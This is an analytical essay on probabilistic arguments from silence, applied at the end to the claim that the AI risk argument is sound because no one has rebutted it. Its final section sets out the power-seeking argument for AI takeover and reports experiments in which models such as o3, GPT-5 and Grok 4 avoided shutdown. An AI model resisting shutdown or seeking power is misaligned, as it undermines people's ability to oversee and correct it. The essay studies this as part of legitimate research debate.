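One can also work backwards from the conclusion. Anyone who says that a silence raises their confidence from 50 to 95 percent is committed to a likelihood ratio of 19, and so to a 95 percent chance that we would have had a mention if the fact were true. With three equal factors, each must be about 0.98. Someone who won't defend those figures should lower their confidence. Historians who distrust numbers still commit themselves to something similar when they write that an author "would surely have mentioned" a fact.

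Probabilities can help even with an argument that seems to rest on expertise alone, such as the one about Paul's letters. Duncan lists several reasons why Paul might have known the stories about Jesus and left them out. Paul might have thought them too familiar or trivial to repeat, considered them unreliable compared with his own revelation, or disliked what they taught. In Duncan's view, the number of these explanations seems to outweigh the single claim that Paul did not know the stories. But their number matters less than how probable each explanation is and how likely Paul would be to stay silent if it were true.

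Suppose Paul knew the story of Jesus's trial. An expert might think there was a 40 percent chance that he considered it too familiar to repeat, a 20 percent chance that he distrusted or disliked it, and a 40 percent chance that he had no reason to avoid it. Suppose the chances of his leaving it out of every surviving letter in these three cases are 80, 90 and 30 percent. The overall chance of silence is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, which is 0.62. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6 and turns even odds into a 62 percent probability that he did not know the story. A second expert, who halves the chances of the first two cases and adds the difference to the third, would get 68 percent. Both experts would treat Paul's silence as mild evidence that he did not know the story, despite disagreeing considerably about his character.

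Others can question these estimates using Paul's letters, and Duncan supplies some of the material. Paul lists the appearances of the risen Jesus for the Corinthians, though he had presumably already told them about these, so familiarity did not always keep him from repeating things. When he describes his quarrel with Peter at Antioch, he doesn't mention Peter's failure at the time of Jesus's arrest and trial, though it would have been useful to bring up. A critic could answer that Paul did not want to humiliate a man whose support he needed. Each of these points raises or lowers one particular estimate for reasons a non-specialist can follow, so readers can do more than compare the experts' reputations.

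When experts disagree widely about how likely an author was to mention an event, a reader who trusts them equally should average their probabilities of silence, not their likelihood ratios. Suppose one scholar puts the chance of a mention at 99 percent and another puts it at 50 percent. Their probabilities of silence are 1 percent and 50 percent, which average to 25.5 percent and give a likelihood ratio of 3.9. Averaging their likelihood ratios, 100 and 2, would wrongly give 51. The less confident estimate largely determines the result because, if the author was silent despite the event, the second scholar was most likely right about the author.

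The same reasoning limits how strong any argument from silence can be. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the conditions fail completely, for instance because the chronicler was ill that year and wrote nothing about it. Then there is at least a 5 percent chance of silence even if the event happened, and the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 20, however reliable he was when well. Even a small doubt of this kind rules out De Smedt's claim that silence equals a formal denial. In "Silver Blaze", if there was one chance in ten that the dog was asleep, drugged or busy eating, its silence could multiply the odds against the visitor being a stranger by ten at most, which is still good evidence that the dog knew him.

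## Weighing many silent sources and sources with a motive to speak

A chronicler's illness is less of a problem if other people were writing at the time. Twenty chroniclers are unlikely to have all been ill in the same year, so the silence of all twenty should be much stronger evidence than the silence of one. Launoy's rule about two centuries of silence seems to rest on this idea. The reasoning works if the writers were silent independently of one another, but often they were not.

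### Independent silences

Suppose 20 authors wrote about a region soon after an alleged earthquake, and each had only a 0.2 chance of mentioning it if it happened. One author's silence is nearly worthless, with a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25. But suppose the authors are also independent, meaning that if the earthquake happened, one author's omission makes another's no more likely. The historian can then multiply their chances of silence:

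P(all 20 silent | y) = 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115.

If silence is certain when there was no earthquake, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.0115, or about 87, which turns even odds into a 99 percent probability that there was no earthquake. In general, if *n* independent authors would each have a chance *m* of mentioning the event if it happened, their silence gives a ratio of 1/(1 − m)ⁿ.

De Smedt therefore criticized Launoy a little too harshly. Silent writers add no evidence against an alleged fact if they had no chance of mentioning it, however many there are, but each one who had even a small chance adds some, even if none of them was bound to mention it.

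The estimate for Paul's seven letters used the same multiplication, but it is doubtful that the letters' silences are independent. If Paul thought a story too familiar to repeat in one letter, he probably thought so when he wrote the others.

### What a shared reason does to the ratio

Now suppose the king may have forbidden his subjects to write about disasters. This would be a shared reason for silence, one cause that keeps many sources quiet at once. The historian thinks that, if the earthquake happened, there is a 50 percent chance that such a ban was in force and everyone obeyed it. With the ban, universal silence is certain. Without it, the probability is still 0.0115. So

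P(all 20 silent | y) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.0115 ≈ 0.506,

and the likelihood ratio falls from 87 to 1.98. Even odds now become a probability of only 66 percent that there was no earthquake.

If *s* is the probability of the shared reason, the ratio is

1 / [s + (1 − s)(1 − m)ⁿ].

As the number of authors grows, (1 − m)ⁿ shrinks towards zero but *s* stays constant, so the ratio can never exceed 1/*s*, which is 2 when *s* is 0.5. The table shows the ratio for authors who each have a 0.2 chance of mentioning the event.

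| Silent authors | No shared reason | 5% chance of one | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 87 | 16 | 4.8 | 1.98 |
| 50 | 70,000 | 20 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

A 5 percent chance that the authors share a reason for silence barely changes the ratio with five authors, but reduces it by about four fifths with 20. So the more impressive a universal silence looks, the more its strength as evidence depends on ruling out a shared reason.

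The value of *s* has to be the probability of a shared reason for silence if the event happened, which may be much higher than the general frequency of such reasons. A government has little need to suppress reports of a massacre it did not commit, so bans on such reports may be rare overall but likely after a real massacre.

The silence of one source outside the king's reach can be stronger evidence than the silence of any number of his subjects. If a foreign author with the same 0.2 chance of mentioning the earthquake were also silent, the ratio would rise from 1.98 to about 2.5. If that author had a 0.9 chance of mentioning it, the ratio would rise to about 20.

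The ceiling also holds only if the shared reason silences everyone completely. If each author had a 2 percent chance of revealing something despite the ban, 20 silent authors would give a ratio of 2.9, and 200 would give more than 100.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, examine the same problem for unanimous evidence of any kind. They find that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very difficult to reach. One of their examples is the tests cryptographers use to check whether a large number is prime. Some analyses underestimate the false-negative rate of these tests by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴.

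Gunn and colleagues also show that further agreeing evidence can lower confidence. This can happen with silence when people sometimes report things that never happened. Suppose each author has a 0.2 chance of reporting a real murder at court and a 0.02 chance of repeating a false rumour of one, and there is a 5 percent chance, whether or not there was a murder, of a ban that suppresses true and false reports alike. The likelihood ratio against a murder then peaks at about 12 with 25 silent authors, and falls to 3.5 with 100 and 1.3 with 200. Among 200 authors writing freely, somebody would almost certainly have repeated a rumour, so their silence suggests a ban, and under a ban silence is no evidence about the murder.

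### Signs of a shared reason

In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) distinguish sources that depend on each other because they used the same evidence, because they conferred, or because they share a background such as similar training. In one of their examples, a listener who gives a storm a 50 percent chance raises that to 68 percent after a friend predicts one. When a second friend agrees, the probability rises to 82 percent if the friends relied on different weather reports, but only to 76 percent if they relied on the same one.

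The second friend still adds some evidence in the latter case, because the listener can be surer of what the report said. Similarly, if two chroniclers copied the same lost annals, the second one's silence makes it less likely that the first merely skipped an entry. But it doesn't help us judge whether the annalist would have recorded the event.

A historian can look for the following signs:

- **A common source.** The authors share wording, mistakes or an unusual order of events. If 20 authors faithfully copied four lost works, and each lost work had a 0.2 chance of mentioning the earthquake, the ratio is 2.4 instead of 87.
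- **A genre.** Works of one kind omit a whole class of facts that other works from the same period include. Twenty saints' lives that say nothing about grain prices are hardly better evidence than one.
- **A patron.** The authors depended on the same court, army or religious order. Brooks warns that the more official a text is, the more compromised it may be as a source.
- **A censor.** Mentions stop at a border, or begin soon after a ruler's death. Brooks notes that comparing early and late documents in the same series sometimes reveals what people suppressed or later removed.
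- **A norm.** People discuss the matter in private letters but not in print. A professional norm could keep machine learning experts from publishing rebuttals in the same way.

Counting comparable facts can also reveal a shared reason for silence that nobody has thought of. Suppose excavations show that a town had 20 fires, and each of two annalists mentions ten of them. If they chose independently, we would expect both to miss about five of the same fires. If they both missed the same nine, they probably had a shared reason for leaving those fires out. The reason may just be that those fires were small, but if the disputed fire was small too, the historian should not count the two silences as independent.

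These checks will not give an exact value for *s*. As Pilditch and colleagues point out, we usually don't know who else our sources have talked to. They also show that the standard probabilistic tool, the Bayesian network, can fail even when we do know. If we hear only from a third friend, who has combined what the first two said, we have to judge how well he allowed for their shared weather report. A historian can at best give the likelihood ratio for several plausible values of *s*.

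### When a source ignores a question

Most chroniclers were silent about things nobody had asked them about. When a source ignores a direct question, the mention condition is much easier to defend, but it matters what the source wanted people to believe. A finance minister presumably wants people to believe his reforms succeeded, so if he ignores a question about them, we have some reason to think they failed, whether the question was "Did your reforms fail?" or "Did your reforms succeed?"

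Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, explain this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how several uncertain things affect one another, with a probability attached to each. Theirs uses the source's expertise, the direction and strength of the source's bias, and how important it is for the source to be accurate. It has the following rules:

1. A source with expertise knows whether the claim is true. A source without it has no belief either way.
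2. A source without a strong bias says what they believe, and is silent if they have no belief.
3. A strongly biased source under little pressure to be accurate says whatever suits them.
4. A strongly biased source who has to be accurate speaks only if they believe what suits them. Otherwise they are silent.

Suppose the claim is that the reforms failed, and four things each have a 0.8 chance of being true: the minister knows whether they failed, he is strongly biased, any bias he has runs against the claim, and he has to be accurate. If the claim is true, he can be silent because he knows it is true and wants to deny it but cannot honestly do so, which has a probability of 0.8⁴, or 0.41. He can also be silent because he doesn't know and is either unbiased or unable to bluff, which adds 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.64), or 0.17. His total chance of silence is 0.58.

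If the claim is false, the ignorant minister is still silent with probability 0.17. An informed minister is silent only in the unlikely case that he wanted people to think the reforms had failed, which adds 0.8³ × 0.2, or 0.10. Silence is therefore about 2.1 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so it raises the claim's probability from 50 to 68 percent.

If the chance that he knows drops to 0.2, the result is only 53 percent, because ignorance explains his silence well. If the chance that he has to be accurate drops to 0.2, the result is 64 percent. This fall is small because a biased minister who felt free to lie would have denied the claim, so his silence suggests that he did not feel free to. Silence is most informative when a source certainly knew the answer and wanted to deny the claim, but could not lie.

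A general ban on speaking weakens this inference too. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that lawyers have told the minister to say nothing, whether the reforms worked or failed. Silence is then only 1.2 times as probable if the reforms failed, and the probability that they failed is 55 percent. Young and colleagues mention legal proceedings as a reason for silence that someone could add to the network.

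### Two tests of the model

In their first study, 325 British participants read eight short dialogues about a politician in an unnamed country who ignored a question about tax reforms. An expert report on the reforms had gone privately to senior economic officials. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member of parliament from outside the finance department. The question came either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. Some questions were about whether the reforms had improved the nation's wealth, and others were about whether they had worsened its debt. After each dialogue, participants rated what a listener should believe about the reforms.

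A separate group of 49 people estimated how biased and how well informed such politicians would be, and how much they would care about accuracy. Young and colleagues put these estimates into the network and compared the results with the main group's ratings. The network explained 98 percent of the variance in the average ratings, with a typical error of less than two percentage points.

The fit is impressive, but it is to eight averages, and averaging removes most of the disagreement between individuals. A simpler model that got only the direction of each change right might also have explained much of the variance, because the politician's bias had by far the largest effect. Accuracy had the smallest effect of the three, as in the worked example.

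The second study gave more mixed results. Participants read that Keith said nothing when asked whether his colleague Carl had committed some misdemeanour, such as embezzling money or faking illness to go on holiday. The scenarios varied whether Keith was Carl's close friend or his enemy, whether the two worked together every day or rarely saw each other, and whether the question came up at an official enquiry or a company party. A programming error removed some participants from the study at random points, so the researchers obtained 939 ratings from 185 people instead of the planned 1,696 from 212. They had also preregistered a different version of the network, so the study is a weaker test of the final version.

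When Keith was Carl's friend, the ratings followed the expected pattern. Participants also thought Carl less likely to be guilty when an enemy stayed silent than when a friend did, as expected. But an enemy's silence should have counted for more when he knew Carl's work well and when he was at the enquiry, and instead it counted for less. Young and colleagues suggest that participants expected even an enemy to hesitate before getting a colleague into trouble. This is plausible, but they had not found a way to add loyalty to the network that reproduced the results.

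### Earlier experiments on missing evidence

The model builds on experiments that psychologists began about twenty years earlier. Oaksford and Hahn gave people dialogues about questions such as whether a drug had side effects. People found "no side effects" more convincing after 50 tests than after one, and more convincing when the listener in the dialogue already leaned toward believing it. Positive evidence of an effect convinced them more than a failure to find one.

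Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, replicated these findings with 73 people and new topics. They varied the reliability of the source instead of the number of tests, for example by replacing members of a research body with passers-by in a television interview. On a scale from 0 to 10, arguments from reliable sources scored 5.6 and those from unreliable sources scored 3.2. Positive and negative arguments differed much less, scoring 4.5 and 4.3.

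Hahn and colleagues' second experiment was about arguments that something is true because nobody has said it is false, which is also the form of the argument from missing rebuttals. Their example is more reasonable than the usual textbook one about ghosts. The organiser of a staff picnic says that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This is no evidence that he is coming if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everyone has replied, Smith is coming. In between, confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies.

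Seventy-two students rated arguments based on a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable, and found some of them fairly convincing. In the library case, they gave an average of 6.2 out of 10 to the inference that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not say it was missing, but only 4.0 to the inference that a book was missing because the catalogue did not say it was there. The students did not treat either form of argument as always bad, and their ratings depended on the kind of record.

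*Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) studied omissions in a reference letter. In the study, 95 students read a fictional application to study mathematics from a pupil called James. Some then read a reference from his maths teacher saying only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, which lowered their opinion of his application. The same words had no reliable effect when they came from a tutor who met him once a term, and they slightly raised students' opinion when they followed strong praise of his mathematics. A maths teacher who thought James talented would have known it and said so, but the tutor might not have known.

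Harris and colleagues also asked the students how likely the referee was to mention James's ability if he had it and if he did not. For the students who read only the weak reference, the correlation between their actual ratings and the ratings calculated from these answers was 0.43. That is about 18 percent of the variance between individuals, compared with the 98 percent that Young and colleagues reported for averages. People as a group may respond to silence much as Bayes' rule requires, even though many individuals depart from it considerably.

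### From how people reason to how they should

People sometimes infer too little from silence. In economic theory, a buyer should assume the worst about a silent seller who knows a product's quality, can reveal it freely and cannot lie. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A buyer who hears nothing might guess 50, but a seller with anything better than 50 would have revealed it. The buyer should therefore lower the guess to 25. The same reasoning then applies to sellers above 25, and repeating it brings the guess down towards 0.

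In practice, buyers often don't take this reasoning far enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a game of this kind. The informed players withheld unfavourable information, and many of the others were not suspicious enough of their silence unless they had repeated feedback.

How people react to withheld information depends partly on the setting. Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024), in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, asked 1,811 people how much they would like to eat at a restaurant, which disclosed its hygiene grade to some of them and not to others. People who heard an employee refuse to give the grade over the phone reacted much more strongly than people who saw it marked as unreported on a review site, and were more likely to remember that it was missing. This may be why the participants in Young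 and colleagues' study reasoned so well, since every dialogue drew attention to a politician ignoring a question.

McGrew complains that people who argue from silence overestimate the chance that a source would have mentioned something, so they infer too much from the silence. This is compatible with the results about buyers. A buyer who doesn't notice an omission learns nothing from it, while a historian who has spent months looking for a mention may give its absence too much weight.

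At most, these experiments show that people's conclusions about silence fit their own assumptions about how sources behave. They cannot show that the conclusions are true, because Carl, James and the politicians were fictional and there was no fact about them to get right. If the assumptions are wrong, for example because ministers ignore nearly every question they hear in the street, a conclusion that fits them can still be mistaken.

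Hahn and colleagues do give the data a modest role in deciding how people should reason. They argue that any standard of good argument should preserve our main intuitions about which arguments are stronger, and that researchers should not assume everyone shares their own. This is sensible, but widespread intuitions can be wrong. Pilditch and colleagues report that people fail to see how much of the evidence is redundant when several sources relied on the same information. A historian who finds the silence of twenty authors overwhelming may be making this mistake, and the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/s however many readers share the historian's intuition.

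## Stating the argument from missing rebuttals to AI risk

The best-known AI risk argument holds that powerful AI systems would try to take control from people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) treats the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version as a leading one. It has six premises: (1) by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build such systems with the goals we intend than to build misaligned ones, which have the wrong goals but still look attractive to use; (4) some misaligned systems will seek power over people; (5) they will disempower humanity completely; and (6) that will be a catastrophe. The fourth premise usually rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the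 same means, such as resources and self-preservation. For example, a system with the goal of curing cancer cannot finish if people switch it off, so it has a reason to stop them even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

Someone who finds this persuasive, but doubts that they would notice a mistake in it, might reason as follows:

1. If the argument had a serious flaw, experts would have found it.
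2. Experts who found it would have published a careful rebuttal, meaning a public reply that states the argument correctly, names the step that fails and gives reasons.
3. No careful rebuttal exists.
4. So the argument is probably sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them.

Steps 1 and 2 apply the knowledge and mention conditions to a whole profession instead of one chronicler. Step 3 is the result of a search.

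### Who has argued this way

The fullest defence of this reasoning is *The failure of counter-arguments argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong from about 2013. Its author, whom commenters call Stuart, is evidently Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong observes that a well-written case for AI risk can carry a reader away, as a case for Marxism or creationism can, and that nobody can yet check it against events. He recommends checking how well it has withstood objections from hostile experts, who know the subject and want to find its weaknesses. If their objections keep failing, he considers that much stronger evidence than anything in the argument itself. He weights the failed objections at 70 percent and the argument at 30 percent.

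Armstrong doesn't say what the percentages measure, but they can be interpreted using likelihood ratios. Suppose the whole case multiplies the odds in favour of AI risk by 10. Since likelihood ratios multiply, the 70 percent from failed objections is a ratio of 10^0.7, or about 5, and the argument itself accounts for the remaining factor of 2. A ratio of 5 requires an 80 percent chance that a flawed argument would have met a successful rebuttal by now. If the whole case multiplied the odds by 100, the failed objections would need a ratio of about 25, and the required chance would be 96 percent. When a commenter asked whether he was assuming that effective criticisms would be published where we could find them, Armstrong said he was and that he thought the assumption was reasonable.

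He also admitted that the most prominent people in AI had not yet taken "a really good swing at it". He meant this as a reason the 70 percent was not higher. The admission seems more damaging than that, because failed attempts by these people would have been the most informative.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a weaker claim than Armstrong's. Its page *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!* says that many eminent AI scientists are gravely concerned, while others dismiss the concerns "without articulating much in the way of counterargument". The page treats this as evidence that the field is immature, and adds that disagreement among experts is no evidence that things are fine. It does not conclude that the book's argument is sound, and repeatedly tells readers to evaluate the arguments for themselves.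 This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it still depends on the critics having said little of substance.

People also made this kind of inference outside the AI debate. In "Silent Signals", a 2006 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that silence suggests ignorance when people who know something are better off speaking and people who don't are better off silent. A student who leaves an exam question blank probably doesn't know the answer, but one who doesn't mention Tolstoy in a maths exam may know his novels well. A commenter pointed out that Caplan had never tried to refute a detailed criticism of capitalism on an anarchist website, and concluded that he was "unable or unwilling" to do so.

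That conclusion was safe, because "unwilling" covers every innocent explanation. Three days later the same commenter dropped the word and thought it safe to conclude that Caplan couldn't refute the criticism. The moderator replied that Caplan was busy with classes and research. By Caplan's own test, his silence shows very little, since an economist who could rebut an obscure web page would gain almost nothing by rebutting it.

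### How a missing rebuttal differs from a missing battle

Anyone can read Carlsmith's six premises and look for a flaw, whereas a historian can't go back and look for a battle that a chronicler left out. The silence of experts is therefore mainly useful to people who can't judge the argument themselves. When a commenter recommended evaluating claims directly, Armstrong replied that a large group of experts is more likely to find flaws than one reader is. That is a good reason to rely on experts to check a long mathematical proof. But Carlsmith's premises are short, and most disputes about them concern whether anyone has given enough reason to believe them. Experts can disagree about that for years without having overlooked anything.

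A chronicler's mention of a battle is usually good evidence that it took place, but a published objection is much weaker evidence that an argument is flawed, because people object to sound arguments too. If the chance that somebody would publish an objection is 95 percent for a flawed argument and 90 percent for a sound one, finding an objection is almost no evidence of a flaw. Advocates therefore count only the objections that succeed. Any reader can see whether the annals mention a fire, but whether a rebuttal succeeds is often the question in dispute, and the person deciding it is often the one who claims that no good rebuttal exists.

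An advocate's failure to recognise correct rebuttals can remove most of the evidence. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a real flaw would have led to a correct rebuttal by now, but an advocate would recognise a correct rebuttal only half the time. The chance that the advocate would know of a rebuttal they accept is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, and the likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 1.7. For an advocate who would reject every rebuttal, the ratio is 1. One commenter objected to Armstrong that creationists also find their critics unconvincing. Armstrong agreed that he was making a judgement call, but held that anyone who judges that the critics have failed should become more confident. Their confidence should rise only to the extent that they would have judged differently if the critics had been right.

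Armstrong argued that if a hundred experts all made the same bad objection, this would be a sign that they had no better one. A commenter replied that they might all have stopped at the first objection that occurred to them, which would be a shared reason for not mentioning others. Another complained that Armstrong's post never says what "the AI risk argument" is, and only links to a long document by Yudkowsky. Few people would bother to rebut the vague claim that very intelligent machines might be dangerous, whereas a claim with a date and a sequence of events gives critics much more to attack. Silence about the vague claim therefore does not support the detailed one.

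### When having no argument counts against a claim

Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that the lack of a good argument for a claim can be evidence against it. They adapt an earlier proof about scientists who look for alternatives to a theory and find none. Let H be the claim, and let F be the statement that one has not yet found a good argument for H. The proof considers how many good arguments for H exist, including undiscovered ones, and has four conditions:

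1. One is uncertain how many good arguments exist.
2. The more there are, the more probable H is.
3. The more there are, the less probable it is that one would have found none.
4. If one knew how many there were, not having found any would tell one nothing further about H.

Conditions 2 and 3 need only rule out changes in the wrong direction, as long as each probability differs between the same two possible numbers of arguments. It follows that P(H | F) is lower than P(H).

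To see why, let yᵢ be the probability that exactly i good arguments exist, hᵢ the probability of H if so, and fᵢ the probability of having found none if so. The fourth condition implies that the probability of H and F together is the sum of yᵢhᵢfᵢ. Therefore

P(H | F) − P(H) = [Σyᵢhᵢfᵢ − (Σyᵢhᵢ)(Σyᵢfᵢ)] / P(F).

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of h and f. It is negative because h rises with the number of arguments while f falls.

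For the AI case, let H be the claim that the risk argument has a serious flaw, so that a good argument for H is a good rebuttal. Suppose it is equally likely that one good rebuttal exists and that none does. The chance of a flaw is 90 percent if one exists and still 30 percent if none does, since a premise about the future can be false before anyone can show it. The initial chance of a flaw is therefore 60 percent. If critics had a 60 percent chance of finding the rebuttal if it existed, their failure to find one lowers the chance of a flaw to 47 percent. If they had only a 10 percent chance, it falls to 58 percent. Like Stephens's result about bear tracks, the theorem gives only the direction of the change, and its size has to be estimated.

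The conditions can also fail. The third fails if a reader rejects every rebuttal, because that reader will "find" none however many exist. The fourth would fail if the research's funders knew that the argument was weak and discouraged criticism for that reason. The silence might then even be a sign of a flaw in the argument.

Eva and Hartmann think the most pressing objection is that the same reasoning works for a claim and for its negation. Someone who has seen no good argument that God exists may also have seen no good argument that God does not exist, and it would be selective to count only one of these facts. They accept that this strongly restricts the inference, and allow the one-sided version only in special cases where a person has no beliefs about possible arguments on the other side. The AI debate is not such a case, because advocates say nobody has refuted the argument and sceptics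 say nobody has adequately supported its premises. A reader who counts the missing rebuttals as evidence therefore has to count the missing support as well.

### Objections that leave the argument alone

Step 3 of the inference is that no careful rebuttal exists, but critics have raised many objections. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts more than 30 of them into six categories. They include the claims that superintelligence is impossible, that we could always turn an AI system off, and that other problems matter more. Yampolskiy is convinced of the risk and compares its deniers to people who deny climate change, so his survey is a better guide to what critics have said than to how good their objections are. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio also answers objections he had heard in conversation.

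Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, give the best support for step 3. They observe that critics of the risk argument appear often in the media, while "hardly any scholarly publications" develop the criticism rigorously. To correct this, they turn three popular objections into numbered premises, and they find each of them unconvincing:

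- The Distraction Argument is that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI already does. Swoboda and colleagues answer that politicians still attend to present harms. California's governor, for example, signed bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.
- The Argument from Human Frailty is that AI endangers us only through human carelessness or malice, which we have reason to reduce anyway, so takeover scenarios need few resources of their own. The reply is that we may need to study those scenarios to learn which human failings are dangerous.
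- The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous system. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on us for energy and computer chips, at least until the economy was fully automated.

The failure of the first two objections is almost no evidence that the risk argument is sound, because neither disputes any of Carlsmith's premises. Talk of extinction could be a distraction even if the danger were real. Only the third objection disputes a premise, the one about disempowerment. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could get resources by hacking and persuasion, and could copy itself before anyone pulled the plug. Much of this follows from defining a superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything, and it is less convincing about systems with smaller advantages.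 Their reply about earlier checkpoints is better. People might not recognise a dangerous system in time, or might not cooperate to stop it, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. (Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for that institute, so this is another case in which an advocate grades the replies.)

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a rival view of the future. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. When they tested whether AI agents can do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They criticise people who assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, but they don't set out the power-seeking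 argument or say which premise is false. Someone could use their view to object to the disempowerment premise, but would have to explain why slow institutions would hold back a system that was trying to get around them.

Their post builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, discusses what its author considers the essay's most important flaws. So some critics have published at length and received detailed answers.

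### Replies that name the step that fails

Other replies do meet the definition of a careful rebuttal. Swoboda and colleagues mention one exception to the scholarly silence, a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. Müller and Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses, one to show that AI could surpass us and another to show that it could have any goal. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) set out the case in premises, beginning with the claim that superhuman systems would probably be goal-directed, and listed the gaps she saw in it.

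*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises the orthogonality thesis, roughly that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal. It points out that the thesis is only about what is possible, while the name "orthogonality" suggests to many readers that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, which would make a well-aligned system very unlikely. It finds this ambiguity in papers including one by Armstrong himself.

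Thorstad's paper on power-seeking is a more detailed example. He accepts that power would help a system achieve many different goals, but denies that systems would therefore pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To complete the argument, someone would have to show that AI systems will care so little about such things that they find disempowering humanity acceptable.

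Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most sets of goals favour keeping options open. In one of their examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or be shut down permanently. If it values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2 each, and two states in the right room at 1 each, it will choose shutdown. But most ways of reshuffling these values among the states make one of the rooms more attractive, because the rooms contain more states.

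Thorstad replies that counting reshuffled values does not show which values a system is likely to acquire in training. There are many ways to harm an old lady who wants to cross the street and few ways to help her, but this does not make a decent person likely to harm her. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. By Turner's method, most agents would choose Dreamland. Either we can remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland, or we cannot predict what a sophisticated system would do from the number of states.

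This is a strong objection to the counting method, but Thorstad's evidence about actual systems is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A system that had only learned which answers people approve of would have given the same answer, and Thorstad notes that a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them.

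Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) considers whether people could shut down a system that was about to cause a catastrophe. It examines an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. In a similar test by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply.

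Thorstad concludes that such results are far from showing that systems would resist shutdown when the stakes were catastrophic. He is right that nothing serious was at stake in the maths problems. But he also suggests that the results for the 12 models other than Grok 4 may count against widespread resistance. For o3 and GPT-5, the results do so only when someone explicitly tells the models to comply.

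Advocates have left some rebuttals unanswered too. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering people might reduce a system's options, for example by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), which defends the claim that misaligned AI would probably try to take over, calls Gallow's objection prominent and valuable but does not address it separately. Armstrong's reasoning would make this omission evidence that Gallow is right, but very weak evidence, since a paper has limited space and other defenders may reply.

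| Reply | Step it disputes | Careful rebuttal? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Cannon | That the premises use "intelligence" in one sense | Yes | Whether a version with a single sense would work |
| Grace | Several, including goal-directedness | Yes | Whether further evidence could fill the gaps |
| *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* | From "bad goals are possible" to "bad goals are likely" | Yes, of one premise | Other reasons to expect bad goals, such as flawed training |
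| Distraction and Human Frailty | None | No | The whole argument |
| Checkpoints for Intervention | That people would lose control | Partly | Whether people would recognise the danger and cooperate |
| Kapoor and colleagues | None by name | No | Whether obstacles would hold back a hostile system |
| Thorstad on power-seeking | From "power is useful" to "systems would seize it" | Yes | Which goals training will actually produce |
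| Thorstad on shutdown | That dangerous systems would be hard to shut down | Yes | How future systems behave when the stakes are high |

Step 3 is therefore false as stated. Swoboda and colleagues had better grounds for calling such work scarce in early 2025 than anyone would have in late 2026. Someone who searched only for titles containing "AI risk" could easily miss this literature, which includes Gallow's "Instrumental divergence". But none of these rebuttals shows that AI is safe. Most are arguments that a step lacks support, and the step could still be true. The rebuttals of power-seeking also don't weaken a separate worry that Swoboda and colleagues describe, that people might use AI to make biological weapons.

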